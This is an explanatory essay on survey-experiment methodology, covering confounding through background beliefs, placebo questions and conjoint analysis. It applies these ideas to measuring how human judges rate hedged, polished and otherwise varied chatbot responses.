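$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]}{\mathbb{E}[D \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[D \mid Z=0]}$$

If a hedge lowers the average rating by 0.2 points and only half the readers notice it, the effect among those who notice is 0.4 points. But if doubts about the facts cause half of the 0.2-point drop, they also cause half of the 0.4-point drop. In the worst case, background beliefs affect the rating more than the target belief does and reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

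Dafoe and colleagues predict which background beliefs will change by modeling readers as Bayesians with realistic prior beliefs. These readers know roughly which attributes go together in the world and update by the rules of conditional probability. *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2015), an earlier draft of the article, gives the example of a country with malaria, which readers will suppose is in the tropics. The model implies that whatever confounds a comparison of real cases will also tend to confound an experiment with imaginary ones. It also implies that readers will infer nothing further if they believe the attribute was present or absent by chance.

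### A nuclear power that may be a democracy

Dafoe and colleagues tested the model in July 2015 on 3,080 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Respondents read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. The description was randomly assigned to say that the country was or was not a democracy. Respondents then said whether the United States should attack the country's nuclear sites. The scenario came from an earlier study by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, who wanted to know whether public opinion helps explain why democracies rarely fight each other.

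Respondents also answered questions about ten placebo beliefs, which the edit should not change if information equivalence holds. These concerned the country's region, wealth, main religion, racial makeup, oil reserves and military spending, and its alliance, trade, joint military exercises and investments with the United States. The questions asked about the country ten years earlier, so that answers would not include recent effects of its form of government.

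The word "democracy" shifted all ten beliefs about the country. Respondents who read it were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly white and Christian, and an American ally, and less likely to think that it had large oil reserves. These differences were in the same direction as those between real democracies and other countries. Beliefs about military spending, which has no clear relation to democracy in reality, shifted least, as the model predicts.

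Some respondents received one of three remedies, or the first combined with another.

| Remedy | What respondents read | Placebo beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking abstractly | The situation is general and does not concern a country in the news | Differed about as much as without the note |
| More details | The country's alliance, trade and military strength | Differed less on alliance, trade, exercises and investment, and not at all on military spending; still differed greatly on the other five |
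| A chance event | A gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, who either survived or died, and the country stayed democratic or became a dictatorship | Differed much less on most beliefs, and detectably more on none |

Adding details works much like controlling for variables in ordinary data, because it fixes readers' beliefs about what the details state and about closely related matters. Conjoint experiments are an elaborate form of this remedy that randomizes many attributes at once. Dafoe and colleagues also tried it on an experiment about welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. When they added an assessment of the applicant's quality as a worker, respondents' beliefs about work history and criminal record became more alike, but their beliefs about childhood poverty and future children did not. *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (2021)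 notes that researchers typically assume a name signals only one characteristic.

Adding details can also make matters worse. Suppose a researcher sets the nuclear scenario in the Middle East to stop respondents from guessing the region. In the 2015 draft's data, the correlation between a country being democratic and being Islamic is −0.47 worldwide but −0.67 in the Middle East, so respondents can now infer more about religion from the word "democracy". Adding more details may eventually produce a country that nobody finds believable.

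The chance event worked best because readers can't infer anything about a country's oil reserves from whether a gunman hits his target. But it can still have side effects, as readers may sympathize with a president who has just survived a shooting. Dafoe and colleagues therefore wrote a second version in which the victim was a dictator whose death led to democracy, and found a similar effect. Both versions concern fragile countries where a single assassination can change the government, so the results may not apply to stable countries such as Belgium.

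The main finding, that respondents were less willing to attack a democracy, held in every design. The estimated effect was slightly larger with the chance event than without it. In this case, at least, the unbalanced background beliefs had not produced a false conclusion.

### Why a fair lottery was not enough

A lottery did not fully work in a childcare experiment that Dafoe and colleagues ran with Audrey Latura, even though it should be the ideal chance event. Participants imagined having a two-year-old and said whether they would seek a senior post with longer hours. In the basic version, with 771 participants, the employer either subsidized childcare or did not. Participants who read about the subsidy also thought the employer was more likely to offer other benefits and help with family life, and less likely to expect email replies at weekends.

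The other 1,003 participants read that the employer ran a free day-care center and allocated places by lottery. Half learned that they had won a place and half that they had not. The differences in background beliefs shrank, but two of the three remained, according to the 2015 draft.

One explanation is that the scenario never gave the odds. Suppose participants think it equally likely that the center has room for 80% of applicants or for 20%. A winner should then think there is an 80% chance that the center is the large one, and a loser should think there is a 20% chance. Both are reasoning correctly about a fair lottery, but they reach different beliefs about the employer. Stating the odds would prevent this. Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that some participants may not have believed in the lottery, or may not have reasoned as Bayesians.

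The lottery may also account for less of the improvement than it seems to. In the lottery version, winners and losers were both told that *Forbes* magazine had listed the company among the best to work for, which could have made their beliefs more similar even without a random draw.

### Hedged and polished AI responses

Dafoe and colleagues' argument extends easily to AI responses, though they did not study them. Suppose a judge thinks that 80% of a chatbot's answers are correct, and that it hedges in 20% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the judge should think that a hedged answer has a 57% chance of being correct and an unhedged one an 89% chance. Suppose also that the judge would rate a correct answer 2 points higher than a wrong one, and likes hedging enough to add 0.3 points for it. Hedging then lowers the rating by about 0.63 points through lost trust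 and raises it by 0.3, a net effect of −0.33, so an analyst who saw only the ratings would conclude that the judge dislikes hedging.

These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that people reason this way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. They were new answers rather than edits, so they differed in other ways too, but it's hard to see what besides tone would have pushed the two groups in opposite directions.

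*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a test that added hedges only to an AI's wrong messages. The hedges lowered participants' estimates of the AI's confidence by 50 points, which shows that they noticed the hedges. Their estimates that the AI was correct also fell, by 17 points, so they inferred from the hedges that it was more likely to be wrong. That inference happened to be right here because every hedged message was wrong, but it would be a mistake in a counterfactual pair, where both versions make the same claims.

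A hedge can change what readers think a response claims, as well as how far they believe it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people AI messages that varied in detail and confidence. Detailed messages in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most, so sounding surer did not always make a message more persuasive. Some participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it, and this was more common when the AI expressed low confidence.

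Readers infer things about a writer from how polished the text is. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs about politics and then approve or edit an AI-generated version. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The AI versions made the same writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The odds that readers assigned a writer a higher level of education were 5.3 times as high with the AI versions, and the odds that they took the writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high.

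Readers' impressions changed even when the model only had to rewrite the writer's full paragraph. The average shift was 4.8 points across 20 scales, compared with 10.5 when the model knew only how strongly the writer agreed with a proposition. The AI versions also seemed more informative, so the edits were far from perfect. But readers revised their beliefs about the writers' schooling even though it was the same in both versions.

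### What happens when only the label changes

A polished response might also make a judge suspect that a machine wrote it. Several experiments have tested whether this suspicion affects judgments by changing only the text's author label. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One passage came from an English translation of the French writer Raymond Queneau and the other from GPT-4. Without labels, participants chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the labels were swapped.

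The passages were the same in all three groups, so the 13.7-point gap between correct and swapped labels must come from what participants believed about the authors. Queneau's fame may explain part of the gap, since his name was on the label. Haverals and Martin later tried neutral labels such as "Human-authored" and got the same pattern, but only with AI models as judges.

The effect seems to be smaller for everyday questions. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* (2025), 846 people chose between human and AI answers to popular questions from websites such as Quora. Participants who could see the source picked the human answer slightly more often than those who could not, though they still mostly preferred the AI answers. The main estimate is 0.109 on the log-odds scale, or at most about 3 percentage points. Its statistical significance is doubtful because the analysis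 grouped participants by gender to calculate the standard errors, which gives too few groups for that method.

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) measured what readers think of an author rather than which text they choose. They asked 261 people in Japan to read several texts and rate each one's author, told them that AI had written or edited a certain percentage of each text, and asked for the ratings again. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, and fell most for personal writing. Since the same people answered the same questions twice, some may have guessed that the researchers expected a change.

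These experiments show that beliefs about a text's source can change how people judge it, but not that polishing a response creates such beliefs. Readers who only suspect a source are probably influenced less than readers who are told it. Visitors to a site like Arena know that both responses come from AI models, so they are more likely to take polish as a sign of a better model than as a sign that the author isn't human.

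### Are the inferences part of the effect?

One could object that the inferences readers draw from an edit need no correction. Real users will also doubt a hedged answer, so their doubts are part of the effect of hedging. Dafoe and colleagues accept a version of this argument in their 2015 draft, where they distinguish the effect of being a democracy from the effect of being described as one. A randomized experiment measures the effect of the description, whatever readers infer from it.

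As with the extra length of a caveat, the right number depends on the question. A company that wants to know how users will react to hedged answers needs the total effect of −0.33, so the objection holds in that case. It fails for a researcher who wants to know whether people value hedging for itself, because the effect of hedging itself is +0.3.

The reaction is less stable than the underlying preference because it depends on when readers think the chatbot hedges. If the company trained the chatbot to hedge equally often in right and wrong answers, and readers learned this, they could no longer infer anything about accuracy from a hedge. The total effect would rise from −0.33 to +0.3, even though the wording and readers' tastes were the same.

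Valuing a hedge "for itself" is hard to define, because people may value hedges mainly as warnings to be careful. Researchers could tell judges that a coin toss decided which answers received an "I think", so that the hedge carried no information about accuracy. But judges might then find the hedge pointless, and their choices would show only what they think of pointless hedges. A study of hedging therefore has to specify which of the judges' beliefs count as part of the attribute. For instance, it might include doubt about the particular answer but exclude a low opinion of the whole system.

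### Writing placebo questions for a preference study

According to Dafoe and colleagues, a good placebo belief is one that the edit should plausibly change, that matters to the judgment, and that concerns something the attribute does not affect in reality. To find candidates, they compared democracies with other countries on 114 characteristics. They rejected population size because it is only weakly related to democracy and so would have been unlikely to reveal a problem. A researcher studying hedging could check what tends to accompany hedges in existing responses, such as factual errors or medical topics.

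For the museum example, where the edit adds "I think", the questions might look like this:

| Question for judges | Use |
|---|---|
| How sure does the response sound? | Checks that judges noticed the hedge, so the answers should differ |
| How likely is it that the museum opens at nine? | Placebo, because both versions give the same time |
| How many of this system's last ten answers do you think were correct? | Placebo, because the edit cannot change earlier answers |
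| How clear is the response? | Unsuitable as a placebo, because a hedge may really make a response less clear |

The question about earlier answers is based on the "ten years ago" device in the democracy experiment. If the attribute is polish and the judges don't know who wrote the responses, a researcher could ask the judges how likely it is that a person wrote each one. Nakano and colleagues' scales for competence and caring would also work for some edits, though caring would be a poor placebo for an edit that adds warmth.

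The first question in the table matters because readers may take an edit less literally than the researcher does. In the 2015 draft, the word "democracy" raised respondents' estimates of how democratic the country was by 5.5 points on a scale from −10 to 10, whereas a literal reading would have raised them by 8 to 11 points. Respondents apparently doubted that a country threatening others with nuclear weapons could be very democratic.

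Placebo questions should generally come after the choice, because a question about accuracy can itself create doubt. But the choice may then affect the answers. Hosking and colleagues found signs of a similar effect when they showed annotators responses that belonged to a different prompt. The annotators reported more factual errors in these responses, even though their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Likewise, a judge who has just rejected a hedged answer might call it inaccurate only because they rejected it. One solution is to ask the placebo questions of a separate group of judges who see the same pairs but never choose between them.

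### What to conclude from unbalanced answers

Suppose the separate group thinks the hedged version has a 70% chance of being correct and the plain version an 85% chance. The experiment still shows how judges react to the hedged text, but the researcher can no longer attribute their reaction to liking or disliking hedging.

The direction of the imbalance may still allow a partial conclusion. If judges prefer accurate answers, doubt about the hedged version's accuracy counts against it. If it wins anyway, something else must favor it, probably the hedging itself, provided the edit changed only the hedging and the other placebo beliefs are balanced. If it loses, judges may dislike hedging, or they may like it but distrust the answer.

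A new experiment would settle this more convincingly than adjusting the results for each judge's belief about accuracy. Nobody randomized those beliefs, and a judge's general attitude to AI may influence both the belief and the choice. Dafoe and colleagues warn that this kind of adjustment typically needs assumptions at least as strong as the exclusion restriction. In the new experiment, the researcher could tell judges that the museum has confirmed the opening time in both versions, and see whether they still prefer the version without the hedge. If they do, distrust of the opening time is probably not the main reason, although judges might now wonder why anyone would hedge a confirmed fact.

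Balanced answers are reassuring only if the study was large enough to detect a difference that matters. Even then, they cover only the beliefs the researcher asked about, and they show balance only on average, while information equivalence has to hold for every reader. If half the judges take a hedge as a sign of ignorance and the other half take it as a sign of expertise, the average belief about the system's competence may not change.

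## What do conjoint experiments offer that single edited pairs do not?

A counterfactual pair tests one attribute in one setting. If a rewriter adds a caveat to an answer that opens with a compliment, judges' choices show the caveat's effect only when there is a compliment, and don't show which of the two matters more to judges. In a conjoint experiment, researchers randomize several attributes at once and estimate the effect of each from the same choices. Marketing researchers developed the method to study preferences about products, and political scientists now use it to study preferences about candidates, immigrants and policies. Researchers can also use it to study chatbot answers by having a language model write them.

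### From buyers' utilities to causal effects

The name comes from a 1964 mathematical result by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey, who showed that a person's ranking of combinations can reveal how much each component is worth to that person. Suppose someone ranks laptops that differ in weight and battery life. If the ranking meets certain consistency conditions, we can assign a value to each weight and each battery life so that adding each laptop's two values puts the laptops in the same order. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea to marketing in 1971, and companies have since used it to forecast demand and develop products.

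Marketing researchers usually start from a model of how buyers decide. In a common one, the buyer adds up the value, or utility, of each product's features and tends to pick the product with the highest total. With two products, this is the Bradley–Terry model with each score written as a sum over features. Fitting it makes good use of limited data, but the results are right only if buyers decide that way. Many of these models also leave out interactions, so in them a longer battery life adds as much value to a heavy laptop as to a light one.

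In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), the political scientists Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto randomize every attribute and compare how often people choose profiles with and without a given attribute. Their method doesn't assume a model of how people choose, so the estimate is valid whether a respondent adds up the values of all the attributes or goes by one and ignores the rest. It measures an average effect rather than each person's tastes.

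Conjoint experiments were motivated partly by the limits of ordinary survey experiments. In one survey experiment, researchers changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together in a news story, so they could not tell which change readers had reacted to. Another asked whether the United States should admit more immigrants, describing them as either "low-skilled" or "high-skilled". These two versions are close to a counterfactual pair, and any difference in responses must come from the changed word. But this design tests one attribute at a time, and people may react differently to an immigrant's skills when they know nothing else about the person.

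In their experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues described presidential candidates by eight attributes, including religion, income and military service. There were 186,624 possible candidates, and 311 people judged only 1,733 pairs, which means few candidates could have appeared more than once. That was too little data to compare particular candidates. But about half of the candidates had served in the military, which left plenty of data for estimating the effect of military service.

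### The average marginal component effect

Take a text with attribute $A$ set to 1 (present) or 0 (absent). Call its other attributes $X$ and the rival text $R$. Let $C(a, X, R)$ equal 1 if a judge would choose the text when $A$ is set to $a$, and 0 if the judge would choose the rival. The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is

$$\text{AMCE}_A = \mathbb{E}\left[C(1, X, R) - C(0, X, R)\right]$$

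where the average covers judges, the text's other attributes and the rivals. It therefore depends on the profile distribution, meaning how often each combination of attributes occurs.

In a conjoint experiment, the attributes of both texts in a pair are randomized, so both may contain a caveat. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of a caveat is the difference in how often texts with and without one win against the same range of rivals. People sometimes misread it as the rate at which a text with a caveat beats one without.

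To estimate the AMCE from real choices, Hainmueller and colleagues rely on three assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail with texts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Stable choices: a judge would choose the same way between the same two texts in any round, whatever came before | Compliments please a judge in the first round and annoy the same judge by the sixth | Compare the first round with later ones |
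| No effect of profile order: swapping the two texts would not change the choice | Judges skim the second text and miss its caveat | Compare the effects for first and second texts |
| Randomized attributes: the assignment is unrelated to how judges would choose, and every combination under study can occur | A programming error gives most caveats to one group of judges | Inspect the assignments, which the researcher controls |

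If the researcher also assigns $A$ independently of all the other attributes, the AMCE is simply a difference in choice rates:

$$\widehat{\text{AMCE}}_A = \frac{\text{chosen texts with } A}{\text{all texts with } A} - \frac{\text{chosen texts without } A}{\text{all texts without } A}$$

Suppose 1,000 judges each choose between two texts six times, so they see 12,000 texts, half of them with a caveat. If they choose 3,240 of the 6,000 texts with a caveat and 2,760 of the 6,000 without, the rates are 54% and 46%, and the average marginal component effect (AMCE) is 8 percentage points. A similar comparison of long and short answers was misleading because the long ones were more often accurate. Here, the texts' other features were assigned at random, so they don't differ systematically between texts with and without a caveat.

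The 12,000 texts are not independent observations, because choosing one text in a pair means rejecting the other, and one judge's six choices reflect the same tastes. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore calculate standard errors that allow for correlation within each respondent's answers.

Researchers running online studies can watch the results arrive and stop when an effect looks significant, which produces too many false positives if they use ordinary confidence intervals. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) derive intervals that remain valid in large samples however often researchers check the results. Across common conjoint settings, their method often reduced the average sample size by more than a quarter.

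### Building the experiment from generated texts

Imagine that people ask a chatbot practical questions, such as how to take up running. A researcher wants to know how four features of an answer affect people's choices: an opening compliment, a caveat, a worked example and bullet points. Each is either present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of every answer. The experiment then runs as follows:

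1. For each text, the researcher tosses a separate coin for each of the four attributes.
2. A language model receives the question, a fixed list of facts to include and the four settings, and writes the answer.
3. The researcher repeats this for many questions, with several answers per combination, so that the results do not depend on one wording.
4. Each judge sees two answers to the same question, in random order, and picks the better one. The judge then does the same for a few more questions.
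5. The researcher computes four AMCEs, using all the choices for each.

The two texts will have the same settings in one pair out of sixteen. The researcher can leave these pairs out or keep them, since the model will have worded the two texts differently. Judges' choices in these pairs cannot favor any attribute on average, so leaving them out raises every AMCE by a fifteenth.

One advantage over comparing originals with single rewrites is that the model writes all 16 versions, including the one with none of the four features, so any polish it gives to every text cannot favor one setting over another.

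### Interactions, trade-offs and a less obvious purpose

The design also uses judges' time well. If a researcher split 6,000 choices evenly among four separate experiments with counterfactual pairs, each attribute would get 1,500 choices. In the conjoint experiment, two texts differ in any given attribute about half the time, so each attribute gets about 3,000. The benefit is less than double, because judges will base some of their choices on the other differences between the texts.

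A bigger advantage is that researchers can see whether one attribute changes the effect of another. The choice rates behind the 8-point effect of a caveat might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | With caveat | Without caveat | Effect of caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compliment | 59% | 47% | +12 points |
| Compliment | 49% | 45% | +4 points |

The caveat helps much less after a compliment, perhaps because the compliment makes it seem less sincere. The difference between the two effects, −8 points, is the average component interaction effect. A study that added caveats only to plain answers would not have detected this difference.

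The table also puts the attributes on one scale. The compliment's AMCE of −6 points is smaller in magnitude than the caveat's +8, and judges choose answers with both features slightly more often than answers with neither. Separate experiments with pairs can also rank attributes, but they never make a judge trade one attribute for another.

Conjoint experiments may also make it harder for judges to guess what the study is about. When two answers differ only in a compliment, a judge can easily guess that the study is about flattery, and may reject the flattering answer to avoid looking vain. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that conjoint experiments may reduce this kind of self-presentation, because respondents could give several reasons for any choice.

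Interactions can also make an important attribute look irrelevant. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) discusses a survey in which 1,396 Americans chose between imaginary immigrants. The AMCEs gave little sign that respondents treated Mexicans differently from Europeans. But country of origin did matter to respondents who felt much warmer towards their own ethnic group than towards others, and averaging across all respondents hid this.

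Ham and colleagues instead test whether an attribute matters to anyone, in any combination with other attributes. To test country of origin, they keep the recorded choices and all the other attributes fixed, redraw the countries at random many times, and measure how closely country and choices are related each time. They can use a machine-learning model to measure this, which allows them to detect complicated interactions. If the relationship is stronger with the real countries than with almost all the redrawn ones, country mattered.

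By this test, respondents did distinguish between Mexican and European immigrants. Ham and colleagues also found that gender affected choices between candidates for Congress in a study of 1,583 people, although the study's original analysis had found no clear AMCE for gender. The test does not show whom an attribute affects or in which direction, but it can keep researchers from wrongly concluding that an attribute is unimportant. They could easily make that mistake about hedging, since it may help some answers and harm others.

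### When the writer does not follow the assignment

Candidate profiles in political surveys are usually tables, so respondents read exactly the values that the researcher assigned. In a text conjoint, a language model writes the text from the assigned values and may not always follow them. Suppose a caveat appears in 90% of the texts that should have one and 5% of those that should not. An 8-point effect will then be measured as about 6.8 points, because the two groups differ by only 85 percentage points in how often a caveat appears. Dividing by 0.85 corrects this, provided that the model's errors are unrelated to how much a caveat would have mattered.

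Re-sorting the texts by whether they actually contain a caveat can undo the randomization. If the model tends to omit the caveat when it also has to write a worked example, the texts without caveats will contain more examples. The comparison would then mix the effect of caveats with that of examples.

The model may also add features nobody assigned, such as a warmer tone whenever it has to open with a compliment. The coin tosses don't prevent this, because they only separate the four assigned attributes from one another. Entanglement is as much of a problem in conjoint experiments as in single pairs.

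Unwanted changes could be even worse in a conjoint experiment, since the model has to follow more instructions at once. The large unwanted changes that Chang and colleagues measured came mostly from requests that named three attributes. A caveat may also take a different form in each combination. It might get its own bullet in a bulleted answer but only half a sentence in prose. An apparent interaction between caveats and bullet points could then just mean that judges noticed the caveat more often in a list.

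Before collecting any choices, the researcher can have readers or a classifier score every text on all four attributes. An attribute's score should change when its setting changes and stay the same when only the other three change.

### Conjoint studies of messages and stories

Another solution is to assemble the texts from fixed sentences. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Personalized Public Messaging* (Das, Bearfield and Mueller, 2025) did this with messages asking Americans to wear masks and keep their distance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each message combined one of 17 versions of the local risk information, one of three comparisons with another county and one of three endings, which made 153 messages. The 2,040 participants first picked which of five attitudes to health mandates, from extreme opposition to full compliance, best described them, and then chose between messages.

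In all five groups, the risk information mattered most and the ending came second. Participants preferred the longest version of the risk information, which gave three local statistics and the national average for each. Das and colleagues conclude that people want detailed, data-driven messages. However, the more detailed versions were also longer and listed more risks, so participants may have reacted to either of those. The ranking of the attributes is also doubtful, because conjoint studies commonly measure an attribute's importance by the gap between its best and worst versions. An attribute with 17 versions is more likely than one with three to include a very good or very bad one.

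The endings allow a cleaner comparison. In one, a similar county followed the mandates and its death rate stabilized, while in the other it did not follow them and its death rate rose. The wording is otherwise almost the same. All five groups preferred the success story.

Das and colleagues also had GPT models play the five types of people and judge the same messages. The models' preferences correlated very strongly with the participants'. Using the models cost about $15, compared with $1,200 for 400 participants. But the correlation may reflect little more than a shared preference for detail, since 17 of the 23 versions compared were versions of the risk information. In a second scenario, about voting and road repairs, ChatGPT helped write the messages and only models judged them, so the results are not evidence about people.

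*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2023) applied the AMCE formula to 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In one story, two children break a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child, and only one of the two was allowed on it. For each story, 25 people answered a yes-or-no question about whether someone or something had caused the outcome, or whether an action was morally permissible. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an abnormal event the cause than a normal one. Abnormality had a larger effect on the answers of text-davinci-003, one of the language models tested, than on people's answers.

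The 25-point difference is weaker evidence of a causal effect than an AMCE from a randomized experiment. Experts labeled the attributes in existing stories instead of assigning them at random, so the stories with abnormal events may differ from the rest in other ways. Many of the stories come in versions that differ by only a few words, and comparing those versions would be safer than pooling all the stories.

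Das and colleagues' human experiment avoided unfaithful writing by using fixed sentences, and Nie and colleagues used stories that researchers had already written. Neither study had a model write a complete text for each randomly assigned combination.

### A positive effect that most judges dislike

A perfectly executed conjoint experiment can still be misread. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) showed that an attribute can have a positive AMCE even when most respondents dislike it.

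Suppose five judges compare pairs of texts that may have attribute A, attribute B, both or neither, with all four combinations equally common. Three judges pick whichever text has B, and if both or neither have B, they pick the one without A. The other two judges pick whichever text has A. Any judge who still has no preference tosses a coin.

For each of the first three judges, a text with A wins 37.5% of its encounters and a text without A wins 62.5%, so the effect of A is −25 points. For each of the other two, the rates are 75% and 25%, so the effect is +50 points. The AMCE is the average over the five judges:

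$$\frac{3 \times (-25) + 2 \times 50}{5} = +5 \text{ points}$$

Looking only at encounters between a text with A and a text without it shows how the minority prevails:

| Which text has B? | Share of encounters | Text with A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 50% | 40% |
| Only the text with A | 25% | 100% |
| Only the text without A | 25% | 40% |
| All encounters | 100% | 55% |

The three judges who dislike A put up with it to get B, while the two who like A never give it up. The text with A therefore wins 55% of these encounters, although it loses 60 to 40 when nothing else differs. (The AMCE is 5 points instead of the 10 that separate 55% from 45%, because half of all rivals have the same setting of A.)

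Abramson and colleagues object to how researchers describe such results. Here, "judges prefer texts with A" would be false for three of the five judges. The AMCE combines how many people like an attribute with how strongly they feel about it, and a reader cannot separate the two from the 5 points alone.

Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2023) accept the arithmetic but consider it an advantage that the AMCE combines the direction and strength of preferences. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so the strength of voters' preferences affects how they vote. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate, all else being equal, but handedness would rarely decide a vote, so its AMCE would be close to zero. They show that in an election that resembles the experiment, the AMCE is an attribute's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote. Ordinary average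 treatment effects also combine the direction and size of individual effects. A drug that saves a few lives can have a positive average effect on health even if most patients get only mild side effects.

They also warn researchers not to read a positive AMCE as a majority preference or as a higher chance of winning the election. The two sides therefore agree about what the AMCE measures and disagree mainly about whether that is the important thing to measure.

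For chatbot answers, the question that matters depends on what the developer is deciding. On a site like Arena, a response competes with rivals that differ from it in many ways. If those rivals resembled the texts in the example, adding A would win the developer 5 more votes in every hundred. If the developer instead wants to know whether most users would like A added to an otherwise unchanged answer, the relevant figure is the 60% who would not.

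Counterfactual pairs answer that second question better. Bansak and colleagues consider it practically impossible to use a typical conjoint experiment to estimate the share of people who prefer an attribute, because each person makes too few choices, so they recommend a different kind of study. A researcher can measure the share directly with a pair that differs only in A. But the share gives the mild dislike of three judges as much weight as the strong liking of the other two. The researcher could find the split by computing the AMCE separately for different groups of judges, if they had asked beforehand about a trait that distinguishes the groups.

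The difference also matters for training. A Bradley–Terry model that gives each attribute a fixed number of points would assign A a positive value if fitted to the conjoint choices but a negative value if fitted to counterfactual pairs judged by the same five people. Adding such pairs to ordinary preference data could therefore reverse what a reward model learns about A, even if every pair is perfect and no judge makes a mistake.

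## What happens when the generated texts are unrealistic?

Tossing a separate coin for each attribute keeps the attributes independent, but it can produce unrealistic texts. Some have attributes that never go together, such as a legal disclaimer full of emojis. Others have an ordinary combination of attributes but don't read like anything a person or chatbot would write, perhaps because the rewriter repeated itself or changed tone mid-sentence. The collection can also be unrealistic even when every text in it is realistic. For example, half the answers in an experiment might open with a compliment when only one in twenty real answers does.

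Unnatural wording is an off-target change, so judges may react to it instead of the target attribute. A combination that never occurs can give a correct result about a text that no user will ever read. If the proportions of different kinds of text are wrong, the effect within each kind is still correct, but the average across them is misleading. This problem is the easiest of the three to miss, because reading the texts one at a time won't reveal it.

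### The right effects in the wrong proportions

Suppose that formatting an answer as a list raises its win rate by 20 points if the answer is long and lowers it by 10 points if the answer is short. In a conjoint experiment that makes half the answers long, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of lists is

$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times (-10) = +5 \text{ points}$$

If only 20% of a chatbot's real answers are long, the average over those answers is

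$$0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times (-10) = -4 \text{ points}$$

A developer who saw the +5 and made the chatbot use lists everywhere would lose votes, even though the experiment was properly randomized and the judges made no mistakes. If $q$ is the share of long answers, the effect is $30q - 10$, which is positive only when more than a third of the answers are long.

The political scientists de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, call the +5 a uniform AMCE, because it gives every combination of attributes equal weight. They call the −4 a population AMCE, because it weights each combination by how often it occurs in the population of interest. Let $x$ stand for everything else about a choice, meaning the text's other attributes and all the attributes of its rival. Let $\delta(x)$ be the target attribute's effect in that setting, and let $p_U(x)$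 and $p^*(x)$ be how common the setting is in the experiment and in the target population. The difference between the two averages is

$$\text{AMCE}^* - \text{AMCE}_U = \sum_x \delta(x)\,\big[p^*(x) - p_U(x)\big]$$

If the effect is the same in every setting, the sum is zero, because both sets of shares add up to one. The averages can therefore differ only if the attribute interacts with some other feature and the experiment has that feature in the wrong proportions. In the example, the effect of lists is 30 points higher in long answers, and the experiment's share of long answers is 30 percentage points too high, so the averages differ by 0.3 × 30 = 9 points, the gap between +5 and −4.

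Researchers can't dismiss interactions between attributes as a rare case. As de la Cuesta and colleagues point out, if attributes didn't interact, researchers could study each one separately and wouldn't need a conjoint experiment. Yet 88% of the political science articles they reviewed used the uniform distribution for every attribute, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text. The review covered 59 articles, according to the supplementary appendix. Some didn't state the distribution, so the reviewers had to infer it from the standard errors. Hainmueller and colleagues had recommended the uniform distribution as a default unless there was a strong reason to use another, which may help explain its popularity.

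### Women candidates in realistic company

De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Ono and Burden (2019) on whether voters discriminate against women. Each of 1,583 respondents saw ten pairs of imaginary candidates for president or Congress and chose one candidate from each pair. The candidates had 13 attributes, and every value of an attribute was equally likely, so two thirds of the imaginary Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion. But of the 296 real Republicans in the 115th Congress (2017–2019), one was pro-choice and two were neutral.

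The reanalysis replaced the uniform distribution with the distribution of characteristics among real legislators from each party. The table shows how much being a woman changes a candidate's chance of winning a respondent's vote, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Other attributes resemble | Candidates for Congress | Candidates for president | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution (original) | −0.09 (−1.71 to 1.48) | −2.42 (−3.96 to −0.88) | −1.25 (−2.36 to −0.19) |
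| Real Republicans | −1.98 (−3.54 to −0.42) | Close to the original | −2.20 (−3.30 to −1.10) |
| Real Democrats | +5.69 (4.13 to 7.25) | Close to the original | +2.64 (1.53 to 3.74) |

Ono and Burden had concluded that gender hardly matters in congressional elections. With realistic profiles, being a woman hurts Republican candidates and helps Democratic ones, and the original average hid both effects. This agrees with Ham and colleagues' finding that gender mattered in such choices, and also shows the direction of the effects. The presidential results hardly changed, because gender interacted little with the other attributes there.

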